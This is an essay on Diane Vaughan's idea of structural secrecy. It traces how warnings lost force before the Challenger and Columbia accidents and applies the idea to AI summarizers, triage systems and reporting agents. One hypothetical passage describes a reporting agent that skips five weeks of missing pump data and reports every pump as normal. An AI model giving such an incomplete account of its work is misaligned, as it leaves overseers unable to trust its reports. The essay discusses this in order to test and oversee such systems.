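# Structural secrecy when AI systems summarize and filter organizational information

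## What structural secrecy is and where AI now stands in the flow of reports

Structural secrecy occurs when an organization's structure, and its overseers' dependence on information from other people, keep those overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody set out to conceal it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea and applied it most famously to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The idea now also applies to large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more), which summarize documents, sort incoming reports and describe work they have done. Supervisors, clerks and middle managers used to do these tasks, and on Vaughan's account, this is where a problem's seriousness tends to get lost.

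A warning can disappear from reports even when little goes wrong, as this invented example shows. A maintenance engineer at a chemical plant writes in the inspection log: "No. 2 solvent pump, bearing warm again, 8 degrees over No. 1. Came down after greasing. Might be the sensor. Third time since they changed the seal and I don't like it." Her supervisor builds the weekly team report from some thirty entries like this one. The bearing stayed under its alarm limit, so he writes "Pump 2: bearing temperature raised, regreased, within limits, monitor." The head of maintenance has one page for six teams and writes "Pumps: minor lubrication issues, resolved." The quarterly board paper shows a green square for the pumps.

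Each author could defend what they wrote. But the directors, who control the money for a spare pump or a shutdown, cannot learn from a green square that an experienced person was uneasy or that the trouble began with a new seal. The words "again", "third time" and "I don't like it" disappeared first, and the temperature stayed in the reports one stage longer than the reasons for worrying about it.

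### Vaughan's definition

In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, Vaughan defines structural secrecy as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". Under this definition, people can know that a problem exists without seeing how serious it is. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the two technical faults and their histories, and that what needed explaining was how they had come to define the risk.

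She contrasts this with individual secrecy, the classic explanation, in which particular people keep bad news from top management. At the chemical plant, that would be a supervisor who knows the bearing is failing and deletes the entry to protect his bonus. An audit might catch him, and dismissing him might solve the problem. But if the supervisor is honest, replacing him with another honest supervisor would change nothing, because the new one would have the same thirty entries and the same one-line format.

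The other half of the definition, information dependence, means that an overseer can judge a risk only from the analysis of the unit it oversees. In Vaughan's account, NASA's internal safety staff were in this position because they relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run tests that might have challenged the engineers' assessments. The plant's directors are in the same position with the pump. If they have doubts, they can ask the head of maintenance, but he will consult the team report.

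The two kinds of secrecy are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Vaughan's *Changing NASA*, a chapter in a volume on the history of spaceflight, also uses "structural secrecy" for cases where people had relevant information but did not feel empowered to speak because of their location, expertise or rank. These people knowingly withhold information, but the secrecy is still structural because their silence comes from their position, and someone else in that position would probably stay silent too. An investigator who can interview only one silent engineer may find it hard to tell which kind of secrecy occurred.

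Structural secrecy is an older idea than the shuttle research that made it known. Vaughan devoted the seventh chapter of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to it, under the title "Structural Secrecy". In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) credits the idea both to that book and to her 1983 work on corporate crime. The earlier book, *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, reconstructs the case of Revco, an American drugstore chain that used a computer-generated double-billing scheme to take half a million dollars from Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Vaughan's curriculum vitae lists a conference paper on NASA and the Challenger that combines the two lines of work, with both "Structural Secrecy" and "Organizational Misconduct" in its title.

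Structural secrecy can keep either workers or their overseers from recognizing a problem. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes employees who break the law without knowing it, because each performs one legitimate act in a chain and only the combined acts amount to a violation. At NASA, the overseers did not grasp how serious the problem was. The same mechanism can produce both kinds of ignorance, which is a reason to think the concept applies to organizations in general and not only to NASA.

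### Three sources, and two effects

The first source of structural secrecy is the division of labor. The engineer at the plant knows the temperature, a contractor knows that the new seal came from a different manufacturer, and someone in purchasing knows why the company switched. No one's job is to put these facts together. Vaughan had already raised this concern in *Toward Understanding Unlawful Organizational Behavior* (1982), which drew on the economist Scherer to list division of labor, hierarchy and "information blockages" among the limits on what management can enforce.

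Hierarchy also compresses information, because a manager with six teams cannot read six times as much as a team leader. Reports have to get shorter as they move up, and what remains is mostly conclusions (organization theorists call this uncertainty absorption). Rank also affects who feels entitled to interrupt. The engineer could telephone a director about a bearing that is 8 degrees too warm, but very few would.

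Specialized language is harder to notice, because the words do get through. To the supervisor, "within limits" means that no alarm went off, but a director is likely to read it as "fine". In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) notes that NASA's documents were full of phrases such as "acceptable risk" and "anomalies". After the Challenger disaster, these struck outsiders as rationality gone wild, while insiders regarded them as everyday talk. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls reading an exchange in which a member of the presidential commission on the accident questioned a NASA manager, and realizing that the commission did not understand the manager's language.

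In *Changing NASA*, Vaughan argues that structural secrecy involves more than missing information, because organization structure affected both the flow of information and how people interpreted it. Warning signs reached the project engineers, who reinterpreted them as tolerable, and this diagnosis then traveled up the hierarchy. The editorial introduction to the part of the spaceflight volume that contains her chapter describes structural secrecy more narrowly, roughly as a lack of communication within layers of NASA's administration.

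If the chemical company forwarded every log entry, word for word, to every director, information would flow perfectly. But directors who read "8 degrees over No. 1" would not know whether that was a lot. They would ask the head of maintenance, who would tell them it was a lubrication issue.

### Weak, mixed and routine signals

This kind of reinterpretation is easiest when the evidence is poor. Vaughan distinguishes three ways a signal of danger can fail to look like one, and the same pump can illustrate all three.

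A weak signal is a sign of danger that does not look alarming when it appears, because it is ambiguous, isolated or thought unlikely to recur. If the bearing had run hot once, during the worst heat wave in ten years, the team might reasonably have blamed the weather and done nothing more. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers suspected that a run of very cold nights had contributed to the worst seal damage up to that time, but they had no proof and did not expect such cold again, so they did not hurry to collect temperature data.

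A mixed signal is bad news followed by news that all is well. The engineer's entry is an example, because the temperature "came down after greasing". Each week without further trouble then seems to confirm that greasing fixed the problem.

Routine signals are the strangest of the three because people find their frequency reassuring. If Pump 2 runs warm at every inspection for a year, the team comes to expect it and may even take the regularity as proof that they understand the machine. Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept as normal what its own design standards did not allow.

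Summarizing is likely to affect the three types of signal differently. A weak signal takes up one line in a long document and may be cut in favor of things that look more urgent. A mixed signal is easily shortened to its latest and most reassuring status, "resolved". A routine signal may be left out because nothing has changed since last week. Even a careful summarizer, human or AI, can lose all three, because good practice is to keep the main points, report the current status, and leave out repetition.

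### Summarizers, triage systems and reporting agents

Software stood between observers and decision-makers long before language models existed. The introduction to the spaceflight volume, describing the work of the historian Brown, mentions engineers who used a computer model called Crater to predict the effects of foam striking the shuttle, and who were unaware of the model's limitations because the process had been computerized. Unlike Crater, which took in and produced numbers, language models read and write the prose in which organizations record their doubts.

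In this report, an AI layer is any AI system between those who observe something and those who decide. There are three main kinds.

| AI layer | What it receives | What it puts out | Whom it stands between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | One or more documents, with an instruction about length, format and audience | A shorter text | The writers of the documents and a reader who may never open them |
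| Triage system | A stream of reports or alerts | A score, a label or a place in a queue for each | Those who report and the staff who review |
| Reporting agent | A task, with access to tools such as files and databases | Finished work and an account of it | The work itself and the person or system that ordered it |

A summarizer built on a language model usually composes new sentences, whereas older programs often picked out existing ones. Given the engineer's log, it might leave out the seal change. That would be an omission, which means the summary lacks something in the source that is relevant to the decision. Or it might write "recurring bearing temperature issue following seal replacement", which is better than the supervisor's line. Much depends on the instruction. Whoever asked for "five bullet points with status and actions" partly decided what counts as important, perhaps months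 before the bearing first ran warm and probably without this kind of problem in mind.

Triage means sorting incoming reports or alerts by urgency, so that some reach a person and others do not. A triage system might label the engineer's entry "routine maintenance, low priority" and leave it unread in a database without changing a word of it. Someone reading a bad summary can at least question the text, but a reviewer working through a sorted queue may see no trace of the reports that fell below the cutoff. The central measure is therefore the miss rate, the share of true warnings that the system fails to flag. Lowering the cutoff usually reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and a reviewer with four hundred alerts will start choosing which ones to read.

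The reporting agent differs most from anything in Vaughan's case. Suppose the plant manager asks an agent to check a year of temperature data for all pumps and say whether any need attention. The agent queries the database, finds five weeks of readings missing for Pump 2 just after the seal change, calculates averages from the rest, and reports that every pump is in the normal range. One system has gathered the evidence, judged it and described its own performance. The human chain included an engineer who had stood next to the pump and disliked what she felt. The nearest equivalent with the agent is the stored record of its steps, provided that someone keeps and reads it.

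Mail programs, word processors and meeting software now offer built-in summarizing, and a report can pass through several layers of summarizing and filtering. For example, an AI agent's account of its work can go into a weekly summary, and a triage system can then determine whether anyone sees that summary.

These systems could also reduce structural secrecy by shrinking each of its three sources. A model can read the maintenance log, the purchasing records and the contractor's invoice together, which is nobody's job at the plant, and it might connect the warm bearing with the new seal. It can explain to a director that "within limits" means only that no alarm went off. It has no promotion to lose by passing on bad news. But it also adds a reporting step, carried out by a system that never saw the pump. Its instructions usually come from managers, and it may turn an engineer's blunt unease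 into smooth, neutral prose. Evidence is needed to tell whether these systems reduce structural secrecy overall, and the answer may well vary with the kind of layer and the kind of signal.

### Three tests for an AI layer

If structure can stop information from flowing, as Vaughan's definition holds, then anyone assessing an AI layer has to check whether warnings get through it. For a summarizer, this means checking for omissions; for a triage system, measuring the miss rate; and for an agent, comparing what it reported doing with what it did.

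Structure affects how people interpret information as well as whether it reaches them, so a warning can get through and still lose its meaning. The summary "Pump 2: bearing temperature raised, regreased" conveys the warning but loses most of its meaning because it omits the repetition, the link with the seal and the writer's unease. A practical sign of lost meaning is a decision flip, in which a reader of the summary decides differently from a reader of the full source. If a director would order an inspection after reading the log but not after reading the summary, the summary has failed even if every statement in it is true.

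Information dependence raises the remaining question of whether the overseer can check independently. A link from the summary to the original entry helps if someone has the time and knowledge to follow it. It helps much less if the director can explore ten thousand log entries only by questioning the same model that wrote the summary. For the pump, an independent check might be a second technician taking a reading with a handheld thermometer.

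An AI layer could pass the first two tests and still leave the directors misinformed. If the maintenance team has persuaded itself that warm bearings are normal, a faithful summary of its report will pass that belief on to the directors. Comparing a summary with its source cannot reveal an error that is already in the source; only an independent check might find it.

The tests also need to compare the AI layer with how people handle reports without it. The supervisor and the head of maintenance removed the warning from the engineer's entry without AI, and many organizations have reports that nobody reads. An AI layer that loses one warning in ten would be an improvement on a manager who loses three in ten, unless it loses the most important warnings or people stop checking for themselves because the layer is there.

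## How warnings lost their force before the two shuttle accidents

Vaughan studied the booster seals that failed on Challenger using archived documents, transcripts of testimony and interviews. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) calls this method historical ethnography, which here means reconstructing from records how people understood their work at the time. She wanted to explain why NASA kept flying with seals it knew were eroding, and why managers launched in unusual cold over their engineers' objections. The presidential commission on the accident had asked the same questions, but Vaughan tried to answer them from the position of people who did not yet know the outcome.

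### What engineers knew about the O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring to hold back the burning gas and a secondary ring as backup. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

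The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test. The designers had calculated that the joint would close tighter under pressure, but it opened by about 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of the gap. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed strongly. Leon Ray reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo. Marshall's booster project manager was sent a copy of the second, but Thiokol apparently received neither, and the design stayed the same.

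In November 1980 NASA entered the joint on its list of critical items as "Criticality 1R". The 1 meant that failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R, for redundant, meant that there was a backup. But according to the entry's text, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The 1R label remained for two years, and anyone who read only the label would have thought the joint had a reliable backup. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, later told the commission that he would have read the text as meaning Criticality 1, without the R.

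On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Managers did not report the erosion at the top-level review for the next flight, and Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system. After further tests, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not rely on the backup, and in December 1982 they changed the entry to Criticality 1. The Rogers Commission treats the joint as Criticality 1 from then on, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA later moved it back to 1R and closed out the problem in its reporting system a month before Challenger's launch.

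The flights continued because engineers treated damage that flights had survived as evidence of safety. After accepting the first erosion, they calculated a margin from it and took later erosion within that margin as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. The board compares their growing body of experience to an elastic waistband. After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers found that gas had got past a primary ring and blackened the putty in front of the secondary one, which they at first saw as a strong signal of danger. Their analysis then reduced it to a weak signal because such cold seemed unlikely to return, the erosion was within past experience, and the secondary ring was undamaged, though none of these reasons explained why the rings were eroding.

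### Four tiers of review

Before every launch, these judgments went through the four levels of the Flight Readiness Review, from the contractors (Level IV) up to NASA headquarters (Level I). The Rogers Commission traced what happened at each level before Challenger's last flight.

| Level | Who reviewed | What they knew or passed on about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Thiokol | Thiokol's written certification did not mention the problem |
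| III | Project managers at the NASA centers, including Marshall | Marshall's managers knew of the erosion, believed there was ample margin, and did not mention it in their endorsement |
| II | The shuttle program manager in Houston | He did not know that Marshall had placed a launch constraint on the boosters |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, with center directors and senior contractors | He did not know of the constraint either |

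A launch constraint formally bars a flight unless a manager waives it. Marshall imposed this one in July 1985, after a secondary O-ring eroded in another type of booster joint. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in "several inches of paper" from the whole chain of reviews.

People at each level had a reason to approve. Marshall's managers thought the joint was safe to fly as long as it passed a leak check at a certain pressure, so they saw nothing alarming to report. The people above them had no separate analysis that might have led them to disagree. In Vaughan's account, project groups sent their conclusions up along with their evidence, and both became the basis for the next assessment. She describes the review as adversarial and open to all, so nobody had designed it to hide anything. But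 presentations had to get shorter as the parts of the shuttle came together, and each level had to reach a consensus. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, both requirements reduced managers' awareness of risk.

The House Committee on Science and Technology ran its own inquiry, with direct access to the commission's database. The board quotes the committee as concluding that the reviews had worked as designed and could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted. In other words, the reviewers checked whether staff had dealt with known problems, and the O-rings counted as dealt with.

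Warnings could also travel by other routes. During 1985, a task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers documented growing concern and frustration, but its reporting line did not include Level II. The top two levels did receive reports of anomalies from earlier flights, but the reports for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

The safety staff should have been a further check, but Vaughan writes that they learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had defined it as serious, which was the judgment that needed checking. The reporting lines made this worse. The Los Angeles Times (1986), reporting the Rogers Commission's findings, noted that Marshall's quality staff answered to the official who developed the hardware. Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of open problems to Houston, where it went to an engineer in an unrelated division. The commission found that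 before 1983 project managers had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II, and it listed a lack of reporting requirements among the failings of what it called "The Silent Safety Program". NASA also had an independent external safety panel, but it inspected infrequently.

### The teleconference before Challenger's launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. They raised their concerns in a call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard them recommend a delay, but his colleague Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager, heard only "some questions and issues" that needed looking into. Lovingood thought Level II should be told, but Reinartz decided against it. Both men had heard the engineers directly, with no one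 summarizing or filtering their words, so the call is some of the best evidence in the case that people can hear the same warning and understand it differently.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people at three sites. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, presented a chart he had taken unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington. It included his main worry, that the secondary ring might not seal if gas burned through the primary one. But as he later testified, it also included the rationale for "why we were continuing to fly", so a listener could find support in it for or against launching.

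Marshall's managers challenged the analysis and wanted proof, but Boisjoly had none that they would accept. "I had no data to quantify it," he testified, only the knowledge that cold was "away from goodness". To an engineer who had worked on the joint, that phrase described a real and worrying trend. It carried little weight in this discussion, which followed the habits of the Flight Readiness Review, where people backed their arguments with numbers. The numbers were missing partly because NASA had classed the problem as low risk and had not paid for enough tests. That classification had therefore kept people from collecting the evidence that might have overturned it. The board also points out that engineers, who normally had to show that it was safe to fly, now had to show that it was unsafe.

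"My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy asked. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, and a senior vice president told his colleagues to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Only the managers voted, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. No safety representative was on the line because nobody had thought to call one.

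This part of the case is weaker support for structural secrecy than it may seem, because the warning reached Marshall's managers in plain terms, along with a recommendation not to launch, and people with more power overrode it. Structural secrecy better describes what happened to the officials above Marshall's managers, who approved the launch without knowing that the contractor had advised against it.

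### Columbia

In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had damaged heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, and engineers treated the damage as a maintenance matter because planners had always budgeted for replacing tiles. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan notes that worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but there was no such trail for foam. The hierarchy therefore had much less of a warning to lose before Columbia's launch.

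NASA had one clear chance to reconsider in October 2002, when a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers had classed earlier losses from that spot as "In-Flight Anomalies", but they gave this one the lower status of an "action". According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them anomalies, so anyone searching it for a trend would have found too few strikes. At the review for the next flight, managers restated their old reasons for accepting foam loss. At the review for Columbia's flight, they did not discuss the strike. During the mission, the chair of the management team looked up the earlier rationale and called it "lousy" in an email.

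After cameras showed the debris strike on Columbia, engineers at several centers wanted military images of the wing. Program managers cancelled a request from the Kennedy Space Center and apologized to the Defense Department for not using "proper channels". They told the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images, without explaining how. To do that, the team had to show that the wing might be in danger, which it could not do without the images.

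The team instead relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts damage from debris, even though the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed to handle. In a 40-minute briefing, the team reported that its analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received the briefing thought the analysis was rigorous. That manager reduced the briefing to a three-minute item for the mission's management team, which omitted the uncertainties. Emails from worried engineers at two centers never reached the management team. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

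The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also printed an analysis of one of the briefing slides by Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert in the presentation of information. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte pointed out that this referred to the choice of test models, though a reader might think it meant that the damage estimate was cautious. The slide arranged 11 short sentences in six levels of headings and bullets. It used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to enough damage to kill everyone on board. On the last line, engineers gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. Tufte suggested that a better title would have stated the "irrelevance" of the models.

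That slide is a good example of a warning that lost its force even though it included everything essential about the test data. A reader who reached the bottom could have calculated the ratio of 1,920 to 3. How much the slide mattered is less clear. Nobody has shown that the same managers would have acted on a clearer one, and the board concluded that program leaders had decided the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. The board complained more broadly that NASA had come to use slides in place of technical papers. Officials even gave the board's own investigators slides instead of reports.

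### Communication failure, blame and Vaughan's reply

The Rogers Commission attributed the decision to launch Challenger partly to "failures in communication". It concluded that the officials who approved the flight would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts. Mulloy denied that anything had been withheld. When asked whom he had told about the O-rings, he answered, "Everyone, sir," and pointed to the records of the reviews. The commission replied that he had not conveyed the seriousness of the concern to Level I.

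Vaughan objects to the "communication failure" label because it draws attention to individual middle managers rather than the structure they worked in. NASA responded to the commission's report with new procedures, and the managers involved were transferred or took early retirement, but seventeen years later it lost Columbia. The second accident doesn't quite prove her point, because by her own account NASA also failed to set up the independent safety office in the form the commission had asked for, and later budget and policy decisions undid other reforms. We can't tell how the commission's remedies would have worked if NASA had carried them out and kept them.

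Her explanation, that the problems were widely known and only their meaning was in question, fits the foam strikes well, as it does the two managers who heard the same phone call differently. But the two officials at the top of the review did not know that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint six times, which was a matter of missing information rather than interpretation. I think the record supports a more mixed account than either side gives, in which senior managers lacked some important information and had also learned to read the rest as reassuring.

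Other critics hold managers personally responsible. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Some testimony also supports this reading. When a commissioner asked Reinartz whether he was the one who decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to Level II, he replied, "That is correct, sir."

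The Columbia Accident Investigation Board answered Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette by saying that a player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff, judging one launch at a time, did not see the risk that way. The board also insisted that individuals remain accountable, and that replacing them would not be enough. These positions are compatible, because explaining why a decision seemed normal does not excuse it. But if the trouble lay mainly in particular managers, it should have gone away when they left. NASA's administrators changed between the accidents and a very similar pattern came back, which is probably the strongest evidence for Vaughan's view.

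*NASA Cultures* summarizes a different structural reading by the historian Brown. He sees a growing separation between managers and engineers, and he faults the accident reports for describing how management changed over time but treating engineering as if it had no history. Engineering had also changed, as engineers came to use computer models whose workings were harder to see and their education moved away from design. On his reading, part of the problem arose before anyone wrote a report for a manager.

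### What two accidents can establish

Both cases come from one agency, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster. The two analyses are also not fully independent. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan describes testifying to the Columbia board, joining its staff and writing a chapter of its report. The chapter that finds the close parallels is largely her work. The parallels may still be right, since the board had its own documents and witnesses, but Columbia was not a new test of the theory by people with no stake in it. Vaughan also recalls predicting another accident at the end of her 1996 book. That gives the theory some support, though the prediction had no date and so would have been hard to prove wrong.

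Nobody counted the warnings that NASA was right to set aside. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the agency was tracking 5,396 shuttle hazards at the time of the Columbia accident. It classed 4,222 of these in its most critical categories, and 3,233 of those had waivers. If managers had grounded the fleet over each one, they would never have launched anything. NASA's structure did not block every warning, since the agency stopped flights, sometimes for months, over faults such as damaged wiring that had a clear link to losing a shuttle. It seems to have done worst with ambiguous problems that the shuttle had survived before. But without a count of all the warnings, we can't calculate a miss rate for NASA's managers or say whether an AI layer would do better or worse.

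The board looked at organizations with better records. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its leaders encouraged minority opinions and did the critical examination themselves when nobody dissented. Air Force launches that went through independent verification failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive, but the board picked the organizations for their success, and they differed from NASA in size, mission and hardware. The figures also measure accidents and failed launches, not how many warnings staff raised or what became of them.

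## Why layers of reporting lose information in theory

The claim that reporting chains in general weaken warnings rests on theory, since two accidents at one agency cannot establish it. Much of that theory is older than Vaughan's work. Starting in the late 1950s, economists and organization theorists gave reasons to expect reports to lose information at each rank they pass through, even in organizations that never have an accident.

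### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) describe uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. When a team leader sums up thirty log entries as "pumps in good order", his manager can't tell whether all thirty were clean readings or one recorded an engineer's unease. The manager mostly has to trust the team leader, so the person who first turns evidence into a conclusion makes a good part of the decision, even if someone else is formally responsible for it.

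Large organizations have to condense their reports, for a reason the economist Anthony Downs gave in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). As Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites it, the number of people an official can effectively hear from falls as their messages get longer. A plant director with two free hours can read four half-hour reports or twenty-four five-minute ones. The short reports cover more of the plant, but each has less room for doubts.

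An earlier paper by the same economist illustrates this loss. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) had to fit an analysis of about 180,000 words into the 3,300 that the American Economic Association allowed. Explaining the model took more than half of those words, so he listed his main hypotheses "denuded of all explanatory material". Readers learn his conclusions but not his reasoning or which parts he trusted least. They could easily cite the list as findings, though he called them hypotheses.

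### Losses that build up from rank to rank

One of those hypotheses is that officials inevitably distort the information they pass up or down. Downs adds that, under many common conditions, the distortions become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

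If some team leaders exaggerated and others played things down at random, a manager with six teams could average out much of the error. Downs expects officials to lean the same way more often than chance would produce, because they act at least partly in their own interest. He calls officials who want promotion "climbers" and those who want to keep the position they have "conservers". Both have a reason to soften news of trouble in their own department. He also describes "zealots", who are devoted to one narrow cause. An engineer who had campaigned against the new seal for years might well overstate the danger. Downs's theory therefore predicts distortion in general, but muted warnings only where climbers and conservers write most of the reports.

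Tullock's *Bureaucracy*, which includes his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, is the other main source for the argument from incentives. Tullock argued that officials rise by pleasing their superiors, which gives them a reason to report what superiors want to hear. According to Mises Wire, he was attacking an optimistic model in which officials sift the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents, rank by rank, until the president receives a two-page memo with the most important parts. He objected that this model ignores whether each official has any incentive to pass on the truest version. Econlib, also drawing on Tullock, links the problem to government's lack of a clear measure of performance, which means flattery, seniority and popularity can decide promotions.

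Some evidence supports the argument about incentives. Athanassiades (1972), in *Communication Distortion*, found that the distortion in what police subordinates told their superiors was related to how secure the subordinates felt. Stockfisch, in a RAND report on American defense management, argued that the quality of information could not improve until people recognized its link with the incentives to produce it. Neither work shows that distortion builds up over many levels, a claim that is more important for structural secrecy and harder to test.

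Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modeled this accumulation mathematically to explain why firms stop growing. Each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above intends, and the fractions multiply. If each of six levels achieves 90 percent, the people at the bottom carry out 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, of what the top wanted. A larger firm needs more levels, so at some point the loss of control costs the firm more than the extra size earns. The model is about control, but the same multiplication applies to warnings and other reports sent up the hierarchy. Honest misunderstanding at each level is enough to cause the loss, even if no official is selfish.

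The fractions can change. If the director sometimes opens a few log entries at random, and the team leader doesn't know which ones, the team leader has a reason to report all of them properly.

### Codes that work best inside a unit

In *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007), Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat explain jargon without assuming bad incentives or mistakes. In their model, people can learn only a limited number of words, so the most efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague ones for rare events. Two units that deal with different events will want different codes. If they adopt a common code, they can coordinate more easily, but each will describe its own work less well. Or they can keep separate codes and use a translator, which is one job a hierarchy can do.

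The maintenance team at the chemical plant probably has exact terms for worn, dry and misaligned bearings, because it sees them every month, but it may have only "anomaly" for a fault it has never seen. An efficient code is therefore vaguest for the kind of event that a weak signal is most likely to indicate, even if everyone in the company knows the code well.

*Information and Communications*, a text on communication in organizations, describes "islands of expertise", where occupational groups have their own jargon and their own norms for adequate performance. Translating the jargon therefore removes only part of the barrier between groups. For example, a translator who puts "within limits" into plain English still has to know who set the limits and what they were for.

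### The data-processing inequality

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any layer can achieve. Let X be the fact that matters, here whether the new seal on Pump 2 is faulty. Let Y be the engineer's log, and Z a summary that someone writes from the log alone. Then X → Y → Z is a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y, and the data-processing inequality holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no step can add information about the source that was not in its input.

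Suppose the pump's seal is as likely to be faulty as not, and the log points to the right answer 90 percent of the time. Determining whether the seal is faulty takes 1 bit of information, and the log provides 0.53 bits. If a summarizer repeats the log's answer 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise, the summary is right 82 percent of the time and provides 0.32 bits. A perfect summarizer would preserve all 0.53 bits but could not add to them, so if a summary sounds more certain than the log, the extra certainty is not based on evidence from the pump.

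This ceiling applies only when the layer has no other source. A model that also reads the purchasing records, W, has a higher ceiling, I(X; Y, W), and its summary could give the directors more information about the seal than any one document does. General knowledge about bearings can help a model get more out of the log, but it doesn't raise the ceiling because it contains no information about this particular pump.

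The inequality also measures information in bits, regardless of how useful they are. A summarizer can lose most of what matters by cutting four words, while cutting nearly all of another document may lose nothing relevant. *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969), a paper on how analysts read signs of political and social change, repeats a story from the art critic Bernard Berenson. As a beginner, Berenson was enraptured by the tragic design of a Pietà. His mentor interrupted and told him to look at the "little pebbles" in the foreground, because they were characteristic of the artist. Almost any summary of that painting would describe the tragedy and omit the pebbles, which matters only if the reader needs to know who painted it.

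### How often one caveat survives

The multiplication in Williamson's model also applies to a single caveat, such as the engineer's remark that the trouble began with the new seal. If the remark has to pass through four layers, and each independently keeps it with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41, so it is lost more often than not.

If an organization adds a second channel of four layers, such as a separate safety department, and it fails independently of the first, both channels lose the remark with probability 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35. At least one therefore delivers it with probability 0.65. Improving the first channel can help as much. If each layer keeps the remark with probability 0.9, it survives with probability 0.66. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, a simulation study that uses Williamson's approach, examines both kinds of remedy in organizations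 with 3 to 11 levels. It considers dual hierarchies, mentoring, and stronger ties between managers and their immediate subordinates.

The second channel helps only when it keeps the remark and the first channel drops it. Suppose both channels use the same language model, with the same instructions at each level. If the instruction for the monthly report leads the model to drop the remark in one channel, the model will drop it in the other too, and the remark's chance of survival stays at 0.41. If the two channels are bound to have the same outcome half the time and are independent otherwise, the chance is 0.53.

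Similarity between layers does less harm within a single chain. If all four layers drop exactly the same kinds of remark, anything that gets past the first will get past the rest, and the share of remarks that survive rises to 0.8. But the same fifth of remarks would disappear every time.

That matters most for a company with many sites. Suppose ten plants have all fitted the suspect seal, and an engineer at each writes a similar remark. If the plants' four-layer chains are independent, headquarters will hear from at least one plant with probability 1 − 0.59^10, which is over 99 percent. If one model handles all ten chains and treats the remark the same way everywhere, the probability is 41 percent. Each chain is as reliable as before, but the chains no longer make different mistakes, so a remark lost at one plant is lost at all of them.

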